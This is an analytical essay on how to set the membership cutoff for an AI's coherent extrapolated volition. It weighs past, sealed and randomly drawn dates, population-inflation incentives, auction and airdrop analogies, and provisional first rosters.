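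Headcount can also matter in Bostrom's parliamentary model. Delegates for a view can use much of their limited influence on a decision they care intensely about, but something still has to determine how much influence each view gets. If that depends on how many people hold the view, new members who hold it add to its influence.

Blueberry, who proposed counting hours of experience, also suggested a cap. If a copy has the same goals as the original, its wish would count for a tenth as much, the next copy's for a hundredth, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + ..., never exceeds 10/9, so a trillion copies would add only about 11% to Dr. Evil's weight. To escape the cap he would have to change their goals, and then they might not help him. The cap would stop the crude version of the attack. It would do less against copies who differ in their tastes, careers and friendships but agree on the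 one thing that matters to him, and it wouldn't affect a race between groups of ordinary families.

V also depends on how much people still disagree after extrapolation, because it is the value of getting one's own way on the matters still in dispute. If a wiser humanity agreed about 99% of what is at stake, V in the two-group example would fall to $16 trillion and the threshold to $1,000. That would end any race to have children, but not a race to make copies at $100 each. Vladimir Nesov argued in the thread that even a very twisted person has some sympathy for others and would leave them a sizeable part of the future. Dai replied that people also want to see their enemies suffer, and that a weak sympathy might not override this. Some people would also put V far higher than the example does. Yudkowsky wrote of a future with trillions or even octillions of lives, and if V were a thousand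 times larger than in the original example, the threshold would be $100 million, well above the cost of raising a child.

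## The case for a past date

A group gains by creating members only if they might be included in the base. In the example with two equal groups of 4 billion, adding a member is worthwhile if it costs less than $100,000 times p, the chance that someone created today will be in the base. If the cutoff is a past date such as 2004, p is zero because nobody can now create a member who existed then, so even a copy costing a hundredth of a cent would be a waste of money.

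### What a past date prevents

A past date needs very little policing. Rival groups don't have to inspect each other's servers, since a hidden archive of a trillion copies would gain its owner nothing. Nobody has to judge people's motives for making copies, because even copies made for work or research, with no thought of CEV, don't change the base. The designers also don't need to guess when emulation will arrive or how cheap it will become.

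With a past date, supporters could also campaign for CEV early, a hope expressed on Arbital, and governments could argue until 2045, without giving anyone time to increase their weight in the extrapolation base.

Copies of people who did exist on the date would have to share one membership. If Dr. Evil's trillion copies later disagreed, they would divide a single share.

The harder condition is that people believe the date will stay where it is. If they suspect that the authorities will one day move it forward, p becomes the chance that they will. At $1 a copy, copying pays in the two-group example once that chance exceeds one in 100,000, and few political promises are that reliable over decades.

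This promise would also become harder to keep. About 130 million people are born each year, and from about 2040 those born after a 2004 cutoff would outnumber everyone else. They would have a reason to want a later date. If a government gave in to them and moved the cutoff to 2045, it would admit every copy made before 2045 along with the people born between 2004 and 2045.

The authorities could reduce this danger by announcing that any change would admit only people who had grown in a human womb. NancyLebovitz, a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, thought that requirement might limit the number of new members enough by itself, though it would be politically awkward if artificial wombs exist. People who wanted to create extra members in the hope of a later change would then need to have babies, which is slow, and they couldn't be sure what their children would want.

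### The dates people have proposed

Blueberry suggested a birth-date cutoff of "say 2005" as one of several restrictions on the first round. Members would also have to be adults, conceived and born without technical help, and not mentally ill, and they could not be uploads or duplicates. Blueberry wanted to block every way of manufacturing people who could override CEV, and offered the birth date as an additional precaution. The date was already past when Dai posted the story in June 2010, but Blueberry gave no reason for choosing 2005 in particular.

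The birth date is the most workable item on the list. Other commenters pointed out that mental illness is hard to define, and NancyLebovitz objected that excluding people conceived by IVF would encourage prejudice against people who are no different from anyone else. A birth date requires no such judgement, and since 2023 it has also made the age requirement unnecessary, because everyone born before 2005 is now an adult.

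Alexandros proposed the time when the idea of CEV first appeared. The suggestion came up in a discussion of whether the AI should study living people to learn what a human mind is, and then extrapolate every mind that fits. Extra copies would add little under that scheme, but someone could still distort it by killing everyone with certain genes before the AI began. Alexandros thought that using the date CEV was introduced might prevent both kinds of manipulation. Before then, nobody could have had children, made copies or killed people to influence the procedure, because nobody had thought of it.

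The third proposal, an exact timestamp in UTC (the world's standard clock time), came from the defender of counting the living who worried that the AI's calculation might never settle. It specifies how to state the cutoff but not when it should fall, so the cutoff is a past date only if the chosen moment has passed by the time the public hears of it. The precision is still useful, because "born before 2005" is ambiguous without a time zone. The first of January 2005 began 25 hours earlier in the easternmost islands of Kiribati than in American Samoa.

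Alexandros's date is less exact than it looks. Yudkowsky describes his paper as current "as of May 2004", and more than 11 million babies were born that month. He also writes that he began thinking about AIs that follow people's volition after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, published in 1997. Someone could also argue for a later date, on the grounds that the relevant idea is inflating the base, not CEV itself. That would suggest using Dai's 2010 story, although one commenter recalled posing a similar trick two years earlier, in which a person sharing a pie splits in two, collects two quarters and merges again. Moving the cutoff from the paper to the story would admit about 800 million more people who are alive today.

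Any of these dates would stop a race. A cutoff set and announced today would work as well as one in 2004, because inflation has almost certainly not happened yet, and it would leave out nobody now alive.

An early date can discourage people from making copies before the cutoff is announced. If everyone expects the authorities to choose the day before the announcement, the effect is the same as an unknown future date, and copies made now will count if the announcement comes later. If people instead expect May 2004, copying is pointless. But they will expect that date only if it is already widely accepted, and a head of government may see no reason to treat the month of a think-tank paper as special. Announcing soon would give the same protection more simply. If a committee sat for two years and then set the cutoff at the day it first met, it would leave out about 260 million babies.

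### Who would be left out

About 3.1 billion babies have been born since May 2004, an average of about 137 million a year. Roughly one in twenty has died. That leaves about 2.9 billion of them in October 2026, or 35% of a world population of about 8.3 billion.

The loss falls mainly on places with young populations. About 56% of sub-Saharan Africa's roughly 1.3 billion people were born after May 2004, compared with about 22% of the roughly 745 million people in Europe, including Russia. The table shows each region's share of the base if the AI were switched on today and members had to be alive. The figures are rounded estimates based on births and age structure, and the regional shares could be off by about a percentage point.

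| Cutoff | Later-born people | Sub-Saharan Africa's share | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16% | 9% |
| June 2010 (Dai's story) | 2.1 billion | 12% | 10% |
| January 2005 (Blueberry) | 2.8 billion | 11% | 11% |
| May 2004 (Yudkowsky's paper) | 2.9 billion | 11% | 11% |
| January 2000 | 3.4 billion | 10% | 11% |

Sub-Saharan Africa today has about three quarters more people than Europe. Under a May 2004 cutoff, the two regions would have almost the same number of members, about 575 million each. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose about a third of its weight, although nobody there had done anything to inflate the base.

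The mismatch would grow with time. By 2045 sub-Saharan Africa will probably have about a fifth of the world's people, but it would have little more than a tenth of the surviving members under the 2004 cutoff.

How much this matters depends on what people still disagree about after extrapolation. If their remaining disagreements have nothing to do with region, a base with too few Africans would reach much the same result as a representative one. African members would also bring their wishes for their own children, though relying on those wishes may not be fair to the children. But the base would certainly be older than a representative one. Its youngest members would be 22 today and 40 in 2045. If age affects what people want even after they have thought for longer, leaving out the young could change the result.

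### If 2000, why not 1900?

In the thread on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the commenter who raised the year 2000 went on to argue against every past date. Using the population of 2000 would give more weight to the groups that grew fastest from 1900 to 2000. Using the population of 1900 might therefore be fairer, but it would favour the groups that grew fastest before then, and the same objection applies to each earlier date. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's increase in numbers should be less legitimate than all those earlier ones.

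Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900, and Africa had about 8%. Today Europe has 9% and Africa about 19%. Someone who wants a 1900 cutoff because they regard the growth since then as an unfair gain would be asking to give Europe more than twice its present weight.

If members have to be alive at switch-on, a cutoff date before 1900 would leave no members, because nobody born before then is still living. To use such a date, the AI would have to count the dead or weight living people by how numerous their ancestors were. The second method would require it to sort people by ancestry, including the many whose ancestors came from several of the groups.

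One reply is to distinguish deliberate inflation from other population changes, as Gunnar Zarncke does. His first version of the rule was too broad, because it covered "self-cloning, birth-control and murder alike". To follow it literally, the AI would have to work out how many children people would have had without contraception and add them to the base. He later narrowed the rule to changes meant to gain a larger share of CEV.

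The narrower rule gives a reason for Alexandros's date. No population change before the idea of CEV existed could have been an attempt to manipulate CEV, so the cutoff need not be any earlier. The rule also shows how crudely the date substitutes for judging intentions, since perhaps none of the 2.9 billion people the date excludes had parents who were thinking about CEV.

Zarncke also compared the base to an estate. A rich ancestor dies and leaves a fortune to all the living relatives. Zarncke said that what a child born after the death receives depends on the wording of the will. Under a simple inheritance, the child benefits only through the parent's share, but under a family trust, the child benefits equally. The simple inheritance is close to a cutoff date, since a family can't increase its total by having children, and the trust is close to counting everyone alive at switch-on. But a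 will expresses the wishes of someone entitled to give the money away, and no one has that right over the base, so the comparison clarifies the two options but gives no reason to prefer either.

He also claimed that old wrongs lapse because collective memory fades, and he suggested asking young people about the Holocaust. This argument is weak for CEV because the AI is supposed to find out what people would want if they knew more, so it can hardly rely on what they have forgotten. Letting wrongs lapse would also reward a killer who acted long enough before the AI was switched on.

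Jiro's comparison of mass murder with mass uploading points to an asymmetry in past dates. Someone who makes copies after the date gains nothing, while someone who killed a rival people before it keeps the full benefit, because the victims are not on the list. A defender of a 1900 cutoff could point out that it predates the genocides of the twentieth century.

The regress is most damaging to the claim that a past date restores the rightful population, because no year has one. Every year's population reflects earlier conquests, famines and large families. The regress does much less damage if the only aim is to remove the motive for a race. Moving the date from 2000 to 1900 would not discourage copying any further, since a copy made today is excluded under both dates. For that purpose, the best date is the latest one that is early enough to remove the motive.

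### Choosing the date to choose the winners

People can disagree about which date is early enough, and whoever decides has some control over the result. A 2000 cutoff would make Europe outweigh sub-Saharan Africa, and a 2010 cutoff would do the reverse. Someone could choose either year for that reason but defend it without mentioning regions, by calling 2000 a round number or by saying that nobody had published the copying trick before 2010. People have had similar fights over the choice of 1913 as the cutoff for land claims in South Africa and 1988 in Brazil.

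Yudkowsky would call this kind of choice gerrymandering, where programmers go through several acceptable starting rules looking for one that suits them especially well. He would allow them about three attempts if their first design failed, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among three carries log₂ 3 bits. He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen attempts, which would be 4 bits.

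Choosing freely among the 27 years from 2000 to 2026 gives the chooser about 4.8 bits (log₂ 27), and choosing among the days in that period gives about 13. These figures overstate the chooser's power, because neighbouring dates produce almost the same base. But Africa's share in the table falls steadily as the date moves back, so a chooser who cares about that share knows which way to move the date without testing any dates.

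Almost everyone who could now set a past date would be a member under any of the proposed dates. Legislators, company directors and AI researchers are nearly all older than 22, and a 2004 cutoff would exclude mostly children. A committee could therefore underestimate the harm an early date would do, without any of its members intending to favour themselves.

Yudkowsky's rule for advice offers a partial remedy. People may tell him what the AI should do, but he deletes the adviser's name before considering the advice, so "give the world to me" becomes useless. Under the same rule, people would recommend a cutoff date without knowing their own age or country. Most would probably want the latest date that still prevented a race, since an earlier one would raise their chance of being left out without adding protection. They might still disagree about when rumours of a cutoff became serious enough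 to act on. Settling that beforehand, for example by naming the day the committee is appointed, would leave the committee with nothing to choose.

### Members who die after the date

About 6.5 billion people were alive in May 2004, and about 1.1 billion of them have since died. The designers have to decide whether the dead remain members.

If members must be alive at switch-on, each death raises the weight of the surviving members, as in a tontine, an old type of investment in which the shares of members who die pass to the survivors. Since a past date prevents people from creating new members, the main ways left to gain weight are killing opponents and keeping allies alive.

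As the list shrinks, a group would also need to kill fewer people to raise its share. To go from 10% of the base to 20%, it would have to kill half of all members, all of them outsiders. That means 2.7 billion deaths with 5.4 billion members alive, but 2 billion in 2045, when only about 4 billion people from the 2004 list would be left. Places where people die young would lose members faster than their ages alone would suggest. If the AI were not switched on until 2120, the youngest member would be 116, so unless medicine had greatly extended life, a few very old people might decide everything.

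Zarncke draws a comparison with an estate, where he says an heir who kills another heir after the ancestor's death usually loses his share. The AI could likewise expel anyone who killed members after the cutoff date. This would deter a person acting for himself, but it would do little about a government with a billion followers, because only the few thousand who gave or carried out the orders would lose their places, and the rest would still gain from the deaths.

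The alternative is to keep the dead in the base and let the AI work out their wishes from whatever evidence remains. Let r be the fraction of a dead member's weight that survives, so that r is 1 if the AI can model the dead as well as the living and 0 if it can learn nothing about them. Suppose a group has b members in a base of N and kills d outsiders. The victims keep a combined weight of rd, so the total weight falls to N − (1 − r)d and the group's share becomes:

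share = b / (N − (1 − r)d)

The group would gain the most by killing every outsider, so that d = N − b and its share becomes b / (b + r(N − b)). The table applies this formula to a group of one billion that starts with a 10% share of a base of ten billion.

| Weight the dead keep (r) | Share after killing all nine billion outsiders |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
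| 90% | 11% |

If the dead keep half their weight, killing nine billion people raises the group's share from 10% to only 18%. Alexandros hoped that one past date would deal with both copying and genocide. This version nearly does, while the version that drops the dead deals only with copying.

The AI would then need evidence about the minds of over a billion people who have died since 2004. Yudkowsky speculates that very rough modelling from "a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some aspects of what people want. For most of these people, rough modelling is all that will ever be possible. With a future cutoff, a programme could at least record what members are like, but nobody can interview someone who died in 2006.

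The surviving records are also very uneven. An office worker who died last year may have left twenty years of messages, while a farmer who died in 2005 may have left only a name that a relative remembers. If the AI gave less weight to people it knew less about, the base would tilt towards rich countries again. If it filled the gaps using what it knew about similar people, a killer who wiped out a community would also have destroyed most of the evidence about his victims. People could also forge or delete records, so whoever controlled an archive would have some of the influence that they could no longer get through copying.

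Yudkowsky's rules on uncertainty would give the dead more influence over what the AI prevents than over what it brings about. When a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, he wants that person's influence to fall faster on what the AI should bring about than on what it should prevent. A dead farmer who left few records would therefore have little say over what the future should contain, but he could still help oppose an outcome that nearly anyone in his place would reject. For example, we can predict from very little information that murder victims would object to handing the future to their killers. The effect of that objection would depend on how much weight the AI gives to wishes inferred from so little.

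## The case for a secret or randomly drawn date

By 2045, a cutoff of May 2004 would leave out 41 years of births. A date that nobody knows in advance could fall much closer to the day the AI is switched on. If a committee chose a day at the start of 2040 and kept it secret until 2045, the rule would leave out about 650 million babies, and nobody outside the committee could have hurried to beat it. A secret or random date is meant to include nearly as many people as an announced future date would, without setting off a race.

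### How uncertainty changes the race

Uncertainty about the date lowers p, the chance that a member created now will count, so a member must cost less to create before adding one is worthwhile. The table applies this to the earlier example of two groups of 4 billion, and its last column shows how large each group would grow if a copy cost $100.

| Chance of counting (p) | Adding members pays below | Final size of each group |
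|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 4 trillion |
| 10% | $10,000 | 400 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 | 40 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 | 4 billion (no growth) |
| 0 | No price | 4 billion (no growth) |

At p = 1%, few governments would pay for extra births, but a group that could copy an emulation for $100 would still grow tenfold. It would grow just as much if copies cost $10,000 and were certain to count, because its final size depends on p divided by the cost per copy. The uncertainty saves money, since the two groups spend $7.2 trillion instead of $720 trillion. But if the copies are made before the cutoff, the original 8 billion people hold only a tenth of the base in both cases.

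The value of a secret date therefore depends heavily on whether it might still lie ahead. If everyone believes it has passed, p is 0, as it is when the committee openly names a past date, so hiding the date adds little.

If the date may still be ahead, people have to keep estimating p, since nobody will tell them when the date passes. Suppose the public knows only that the cutoff is equally likely to be any day from the start of 2025 to the start of 2045. The next table uses the invented prices from the earlier example, in which an emulation costs $1 million in 2030 and the price halves every two years.

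| Start of year | Chance that a new copy counts | Copying pays below | Price of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 75% | $75,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2035 | 50% | $50,000 | $177,000 |
| 2040 | 25% | $25,000 | $31,000 |
| 2042 | 15% | $15,000 | $15,600 |
| 2044 | 5% | $5,000 | $7,800 |

With a random date, copying never pays, although it comes close in 2042. If everyone knew that the cutoff was the start of 2045, a copy would cost about $5,500 by then, and each group would grow to about 72 billion at a combined cost of $756 trillion. A random date can prevent that race while leaving out, on average, ten years of births instead of twenty.

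This result depends on how fast the price falls, though. If the price halved every 18 months, a copy would cost about $9,800 at the start of 2040, below the $25,000 at which copying starts to pay. In the original example, a publicly announced cutoff at the start of 2035 would also have worked and would have left out the same ten years of births, since copies would still have been too expensive. The random date is mainly useful to designers who can't forecast the price. If they announce 2040 because they expect emulation to arrive late, and it arrives early, racers compete for the whole prize, whereas under the draw racers could never count on more than part of it.

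### What a random close does to bidders

Auctioneers have hidden the closing moment for centuries. In a candle auction, people could bid only while a candle burned. The English diarist Samuel Pepys recorded the sale of two ships, the *Half-Moon* and the *Indian*, by this method in November 1660. Bidders tend to wait until the last moment when the closing time is fixed, and a random close is meant to prevent this.

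Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, tested this on 216 people, mostly economics and management students at the University of Magdeburg. Three bidders competed for an item over a series of stages, and each knew what the item was worth to him, between 100 and 200 units. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best to bid the item's full value in any stage that might be the last, because a lower bid might lose him the item and a higher one might make him pay more than it is worth to him.

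One version of the auction always ended after six stages. In the candle version, the chance of ending rose by 5 percentage points per stage, from 5% after the first to 100% after the twentieth, and the auction lasted about 5.3 stages on average. With the fixed end, the median bid was still below 40% of the bidder's value in the fifth stage, then jumped to almost 100% in the sixth. In the candle version, the median reached 100% in the first stage. A third version ended after the fifth or sixth stage with equal probability. About three quarters of its experienced bidders made their final offer in the fifth stage, compared with fewer than a tenth under the fixed end.

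The random close changed when people bid but had no significant effect on the outcome. Revenue was about the same in all three versions, and by the final rounds the item went to the person who valued it most in almost 90% of auctions.

This is encouraging for an auctioneer, who wants early bids, but less so for anyone trying to prevent inflation. If copying is cheap, a random cutoff removes the reason to wait for the deadline, so people will copy as soon as they can. We also can't tell from the auction results how many people would decide not to copy at all. A losing bidder pays nothing, while a group that makes copies too late has still paid for them. That risk makes copying unprofitable in the table above, and Füllbrunn and Sadrieh's bidders never faced it.

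A small chance of an early close can change when people act. The 2024 paper *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* models a financial auction in which one trader manipulates the price by arriving last. In its model, if the auction closes at time 10 with probability 92% and at time 9 with probability 8%, the trader joins before the last moment. The model has only one strategic player, so it doesn't show how several rivals would respond to one another.

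Polkadot, a network built on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), used a variant in which bidding ran for a fixed period, and the system then picked a random moment within that period and gave the prize to whoever had been leading at that moment. On a blockchain, some bidders can see other people's bids before they take effect and outbid them. Häfner and Stewart (2021), in *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions*, show that in this situation a random close brings in more revenue than a fixed one and makes taking part more attractive to the bidder whose bids are visible. Something similar would apply to a group that could copy its members faster than its rivals could. With an announced deadline, it could watch how many members the others made and respond in the final hour, but with a date drawn afterwards it would not know which hour was final.

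Hiding the moment does not necessarily remove the competition, however. *Timing Games* (2026) describes two traders who each want to place an order directly behind someone else's order. That order arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and nobody sees it until the interval is over. Each trader can send one order, which costs c, and the prize is worth 1. Let F(t) be the chance that the rival has sent an order by time t. A trader who sends at t wins if the target arrived at some earlier time s and the rival sent nothing between s and t:

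chance of winning = ∫₀ᵗ [1 − F(t) + F(s)] ds

In equilibrium this must equal c at every moment a trader might choose, since otherwise both traders would choose the better moments. Differentiating gives 1 − tF′(t) = 0, so the traders send with density 1/t, starting at t = c. If c is 1/e, or about 37% of the prize, nobody sends an order in the first 37% of the interval, and each trader picks a random moment in the rest of it. Each wins about 37% of the time, which just covers the cost. *Timing Games* finds that players also get zero payoff in the more general case.

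The traders want to act just after a hidden moment, while copiers want to act just before one and pay as little as possible. But both pay without knowing whether they are in time, and uncertainty alone doesn't keep rivals out.

### Cryptocurrency airdrops

Some cryptocurrency projects have used hidden cutoff dates with real money at stake. In an airdrop, a project gives its own tokens to accounts that have already used its service, based on a snapshot of their activity up to a certain day. The project often announces that day only afterwards. In September 2020, the exchange Uniswap gave 400 tokens to each account that had used it before September 1, a cutoff it announced about two weeks after that date.

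One person can open thousands of accounts very cheaply, so accounts are a fair stand-in for copies. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) cites a remark by Ben-Sasson, about an airdrop on the Starknet network, that blockchains show "account addresses, not people". Fake identities controlled by one person are called Sybils, and people who build up accounts to collect airdrops are called farmers.

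*Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) reports that in July 2023 a single farmer used more than 20,000 accounts to prepare for an airdrop that ZKsync was expected to hold. The farmer ran a fake airdrop and a fake exchange so that the accounts would show the kind of activity the eventual rules were likely to reward. The accounts were ready eight months before ZKsync took its snapshot in March 2024, and ZKsync kept that date secret until June.

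This figure covers one farmer, so it is weak evidence of the total number of fake accounts. But keeping the date and the rules secret failed to deter someone who expected a reward and could create members cheaply. Messias and colleagues note that platforms with no current airdrop also attract users who hope for one later. CEV would presumably run only once, but years of public discussion about cutoff dates could similarly lead people to expect a snapshot.

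Projects also try to remove the fake accounts afterwards. Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between networks, invited the public to hunt for them, and some later projects disqualified the accounts on its list. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) calls reusing the list this way inappropriate, because it is hard to be sure that an account is fake unless its activity or transfers follow a regular pattern. A farmer who works by hand may leave no such pattern. *Platform Building with Fake Users* reports that screening also missed some fake accounts in an airdrop by the exchange ParaSwap.

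LayerZero, another project, offered farmers who reported themselves 15% of the tokens they would have received. A similar amnesty for copies would be a mistake if people knew about it in advance. In the two-group example, a guaranteed 15% of a place would make copying worthwhile at any price below $15,000, even after the cutoff.

### Sealing a date

A committee can choose a date, keep it secret and later prove that it didn't change the date. It runs the date and a long random string through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The committee publishes only the code. When the AI is switched on, the committee reveals the date and the string, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the codes match.

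The random string is essential. Without it, a home computer could hash all 7,305 days from 2025 to 2044 in less than a second and find the match.

Programmers call this a commit-reveal scheme. Canidio and Danos, in *Commit-Reveal Schemes Against Front-Running Attacks*, analyse its use on blockchains against people who see a pending transaction and submit their own ahead of it. They find that it stops the most severe attacks while still letting honest users compete, but that it requires an extra message and adds a delay. The delay is not a drawback for a cutoff date, since the committee wants to keep the date secret for years.

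The published code proves that the committee had chosen the date by the day of publication, but not that the date has passed, because a code published in 2030 could hide a date in 2040. The committee could add a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the date is earlier than the day of publication without revealing the date. Anyone who trusted the proof could then set p to 0.

The committee might also publish several codes under different names and open the one whose date suited it best, so it would have to name a single official code at the start. It might lose the string or refuse to reveal it, and then nobody could prove what the cutoff was. Giving spare copies to trustees would reduce that danger, but more people could then leak the date.

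A leak would matter most if the date were still ahead. Suppose each copy costs $10,000 and most people think p is 5%. Copying is then worthwhile only below $5,000, so they make no copies. If the leaders of one of the two groups learn that the date is still a year away, their best choice is to add about 17 billion copies, which gives them 84% of the base while the other group does nothing. In an open race, both groups would at least have the same information.

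Keeping the secret for 15 years would be hard. If ten people know the date and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. A committee member could also use the date himself without leaking it.

A sealed date can also be biased. If a committee announces a past date, people can work out whom it favours and object. If the date is sealed, they can't do this until switch-on, when it may be too late. The code guarantees that the committee kept to the date it chose, but not that the date is fair.

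### Drawing the date in public

A publicly drawn date cannot leak beforehand because it does not exist until the draw, so no insider could make copies knowing they would count. In 2030 the authorities could publish a numbered list of the 7,305 days and explain how they will choose one. Shortly before switch-on, they could add together the results of several national lotteries drawn on the same evening, divide by 7,305 and use the remainder to pick a day. Someone who rigged one lottery could not control the result as long as at least one of the others was fair.

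| | Sealed date | Public draw just before switch-on |
|---|---|---|
| Who can know the date early | The committee and anyone it tells | Nobody, if the draw is fair |
| Who decides who is left out | The committee | Chance, within a period the authorities choose |
| Can p be 0? | Yes, if people believe the date is past | Only if the whole period is past |
| What people can check | That the date didn't change | The list, the method and the draw |

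The draw's disadvantages are that p stays above 0 until the period ends and that the authorities can't control how many people they leave out. A committee could choose 2040 and exclude five years of births, but a draw over twenty years has a one-in-four chance of landing in the first five years and excluding at least fifteen years' worth.

They could shorten the period to the ten years before switch-on, which would leave out fewer people. But every copy made before 2035 would then be certain to count, and one made at the start of 2040 would have a 50% chance. In the example, making a copy at the start of 2040 would cost $31,000 and pay less than $50,000, so the race to make copies would return.

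The committee could instead draw only from past days. If it announced the rule at the start of 2030 and drew a day from the 2020s, p would be 0, and no committee member could pick a year to favour one region. On average, this would exclude about five more years of births than using the day before the announcement. That seems justified only if people distrust the committee so much that they would reject any date it named, and even then the committee would still choose the decade.

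### Secrecy and public trust

Running all of CEV in secret, as a commenter on Wei Dai's story suggested in 2010, would need no cutoff date, because nobody outside the project would have made copies for a procedure they didn't know about. Of the ways to prevent a race, only this one would include everyone alive at switch-on.

The same commenter admitted he would suspect that such an organisation's talk of a hypothetical Dr. Evil was "a cover for something sinister". The suspicion is reasonable, because a team that had secretly extrapolated only its own members could give the public the same explanation, and by then the AI would already be acting. Secrecy would also prevent people from agreeing on CEV beforehand, and Arbital treats such agreement as one of CEV's main purposes. A rival government that found out about the project early would have to guess whose wishes the AI would follow. It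 might well assume the worst and try to stop the project or finish its own AI first, which is the kind of conflict Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

A sealed date hides much less, because people would know that CEV was coming and what the membership rules were, apart from the date. They could also campaign against having a cutoff at all. But they would still have to trust whoever chose the day. Messias and colleagues list leaks, insider trading and privileged access to the rules among the things that have damaged trust in airdrops, where only money was at stake. With a public draw, people could still distrust the choice of period, but little else, and they would have years to argue about it before the draw.

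## The case for a dated first roster that can admit others

A cutoff date early enough to prevent a race to add members also leaves out people who did nothing wrong. That matters much less if the list is provisional. Under a first roster, the AI begins by extrapolating the people who existed on the cutoff date, and those members can then vote to admit others.

With a May 2004 cutoff, nearly every later-born person alive today has, or had, a parent on the first roster. The extrapolated members, who know more and have thought for longer, are unlikely to want their own children shut out of decisions about the rest of history. If they want the children in, the children join after only a short delay.

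### From first roster to final base

Blueberry's proposal in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is the most cautious version. Its restrictions, such as a birth date before 2005 and no uploads or duplicates, apply only to the first round, whose members then decide whether to include anyone else. Blueberry expected them to add the people left out by mistake, and so saw no harm in extra caution. NancyLebovitz asked whether an all-adult round would lose what children know about their own needs, which adults have mostly forgotten. Blueberry answered that extrapolated adults would remember more. Those memories would still not include being a child in 2045.

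Yudkowsky's own version begins with everyone alive, and its members could vote to widen the base to chimpanzees or to make it smaller.

JGWeissman, another commenter on the story, went to the opposite extreme and proposed that the AI first extrapolate a few hand-picked moral philosophers, whose views would set the rules for weighing everybody else. Faced with a trillion copies of Dr. Evil, the AI would work out what the philosophers would want, which might be to count all the copies as one person. The commenter kodos96 asked who would pick the philosophers, and mockingly suggested that a still smaller group could do it. JGWeissman replied that a small team would be building the AI anyway, and that the philosophers would judge only whether a way of combining wishes was fair, not what the result should be.

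Someone then proposed asking everybody the fairness question, reasoning that Dr. Evil's copies would honestly say they didn't care about fairness and so lose their influence over the rules. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a truly evil person might honestly believe it was fair for him to rule the universe.

A different proposal uses the first stage to settle what counts as human. It works in two steps:

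1. The AI extrapolates the people who happen to be alive, but only to find out which possible minds they would regard as human.
2. It extrapolates that whole class, which might include the dead, the unborn and people who could have existed but never did.

Copying gains nothing in the second step, because the class already contains every such mind, whether or not anyone has built it. But if Dr. Evil's copies make up 99% of the minds present at the first step, they decide what "human" means. The proposal therefore needs a dated roster too, at least for that step.

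There is also no natural way to count a class of possible minds. One commenter on the story noted that for every possible human mind there is another with its desires reversed, unless the definition of "human" excludes such minds. The first step would therefore have to assign a weight to each kind of mind, and that choice could determine the outcome. A simpler variant in the same thread is to find the most extreme minds that actually exist and count everything between them. Adding a trillion near-identical copies would hardly move that boundary, but killing the people at the edges would move it.

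Some people who share this aim would skip the separate first step. They would start with roughly everyone above a certain level of development at some future moment, and let the set grow or shrink as its members' extrapolated wishes require. This gives a powerful faction less reason to seize control before a fixed first step that it dislikes can run. Members too thoughtless to consider who else should count would also probably get hundreds of other choices wrong. Both points are fair, but the idea works better with a date that has already passed, because a future one invites the race to add members again. A set that can shrink also lets an inflated majority expel the people it swamped.

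### Why leaving out is easier to repair than letting in

Blueberry urged caution because if the first round includes ten trillion fraudulent members, "it will be too late to remove them because they'll outvote everyone else", whereas later rounds can add people whom the first round wrongly left out. The 8.3 billion people now alive would make up less than 0.1% of a base that included ten trillion copies.

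The number of copies that makes removal impossible depends on the share of the vote that expulsion needs. Suppose N genuine members all vote to expel c copies, the copies all vote to stay, and expulsion needs a share t of the base. The genuine members succeed only if N / (N + c) is at least t, so c can be no larger than N(1 − t) / t. With 8.3 billion genuine members, a simple majority could undo the admission of up to 8.3 billion copies. If expulsion needed 80%, about 2.1 billion copies would be enough to block it. No such limit applies to admitting people who were left out, because they have no votes to cast against their own admission.

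Yudkowsky reasons similarly about another choice. He would start with an AI that acts on humanity's shared wishes rather than one that grants each individual's wishes separately, because humanity could move from the first arrangement to the second but not back. He also wanted to avoid irreversible steps before the initial process began, and letting in a trillion copies would be one.

Taken alone, though, this reasoning supports a first roster of one person. That person could always admit everyone else, and eight billion people couldn't easily agree to hand power back to one. But a roster of one is a terrible idea because its only member might refuse to admit anyone. Each restriction on the first roster therefore needs to make the process safer in some way, since it also raises the chance that the members will refuse to let others in.

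Blueberry's exclusion of people conceived through IVF fails that test. By 2005 doctors had helped to conceive roughly three million people this way, about 0.05% of the world's population. Even if one plotter had arranged all those births, he would have gained almost nothing, and none of them happened for the sake of CEV. A commenter called the exclusion terrible because it admitted people whose genes had mutated at random and kept out those whose conception had involved some human thought. NancyLebovitz asked whether a turkey baster, sometimes used for insemination at home, counted as technology. Blueberry would have excluded those births as well, "to be safe", and replied to her worry about prejudice that the distinction was temporary. Even a temporary exclusion is insulting, and this one prevents nothing that the birth-date cutoff doesn't already prevent.

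Repair also depends on what the members do before they admit anyone. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity's first decisions might include a bill of rights binding every later system, even if people changed their minds. If the first roster wrote one before admitting others, people born later would join a world whose main rules they could not change. To avoid this, the first round should decide only membership and leave everything else to the enlarged base.

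### Why members might refuse

Each newcomer reduces every existing member's weight. Under a May 2004 cutoff, there would be about 5.4 billion members today and 2.9 billion later-born people, so admitting them all would cut each member's share by 35%. Parents would get some of this back through their children. The table shows how the combined weight of a couple, both on the roster, and any children born after the cutoff would change.

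| Later-born children | Change in the family's weight if all later-born people join |
|---|---|
| None | −35% |
| One | −2% |
| Two | +30% |
| Three | +63% |

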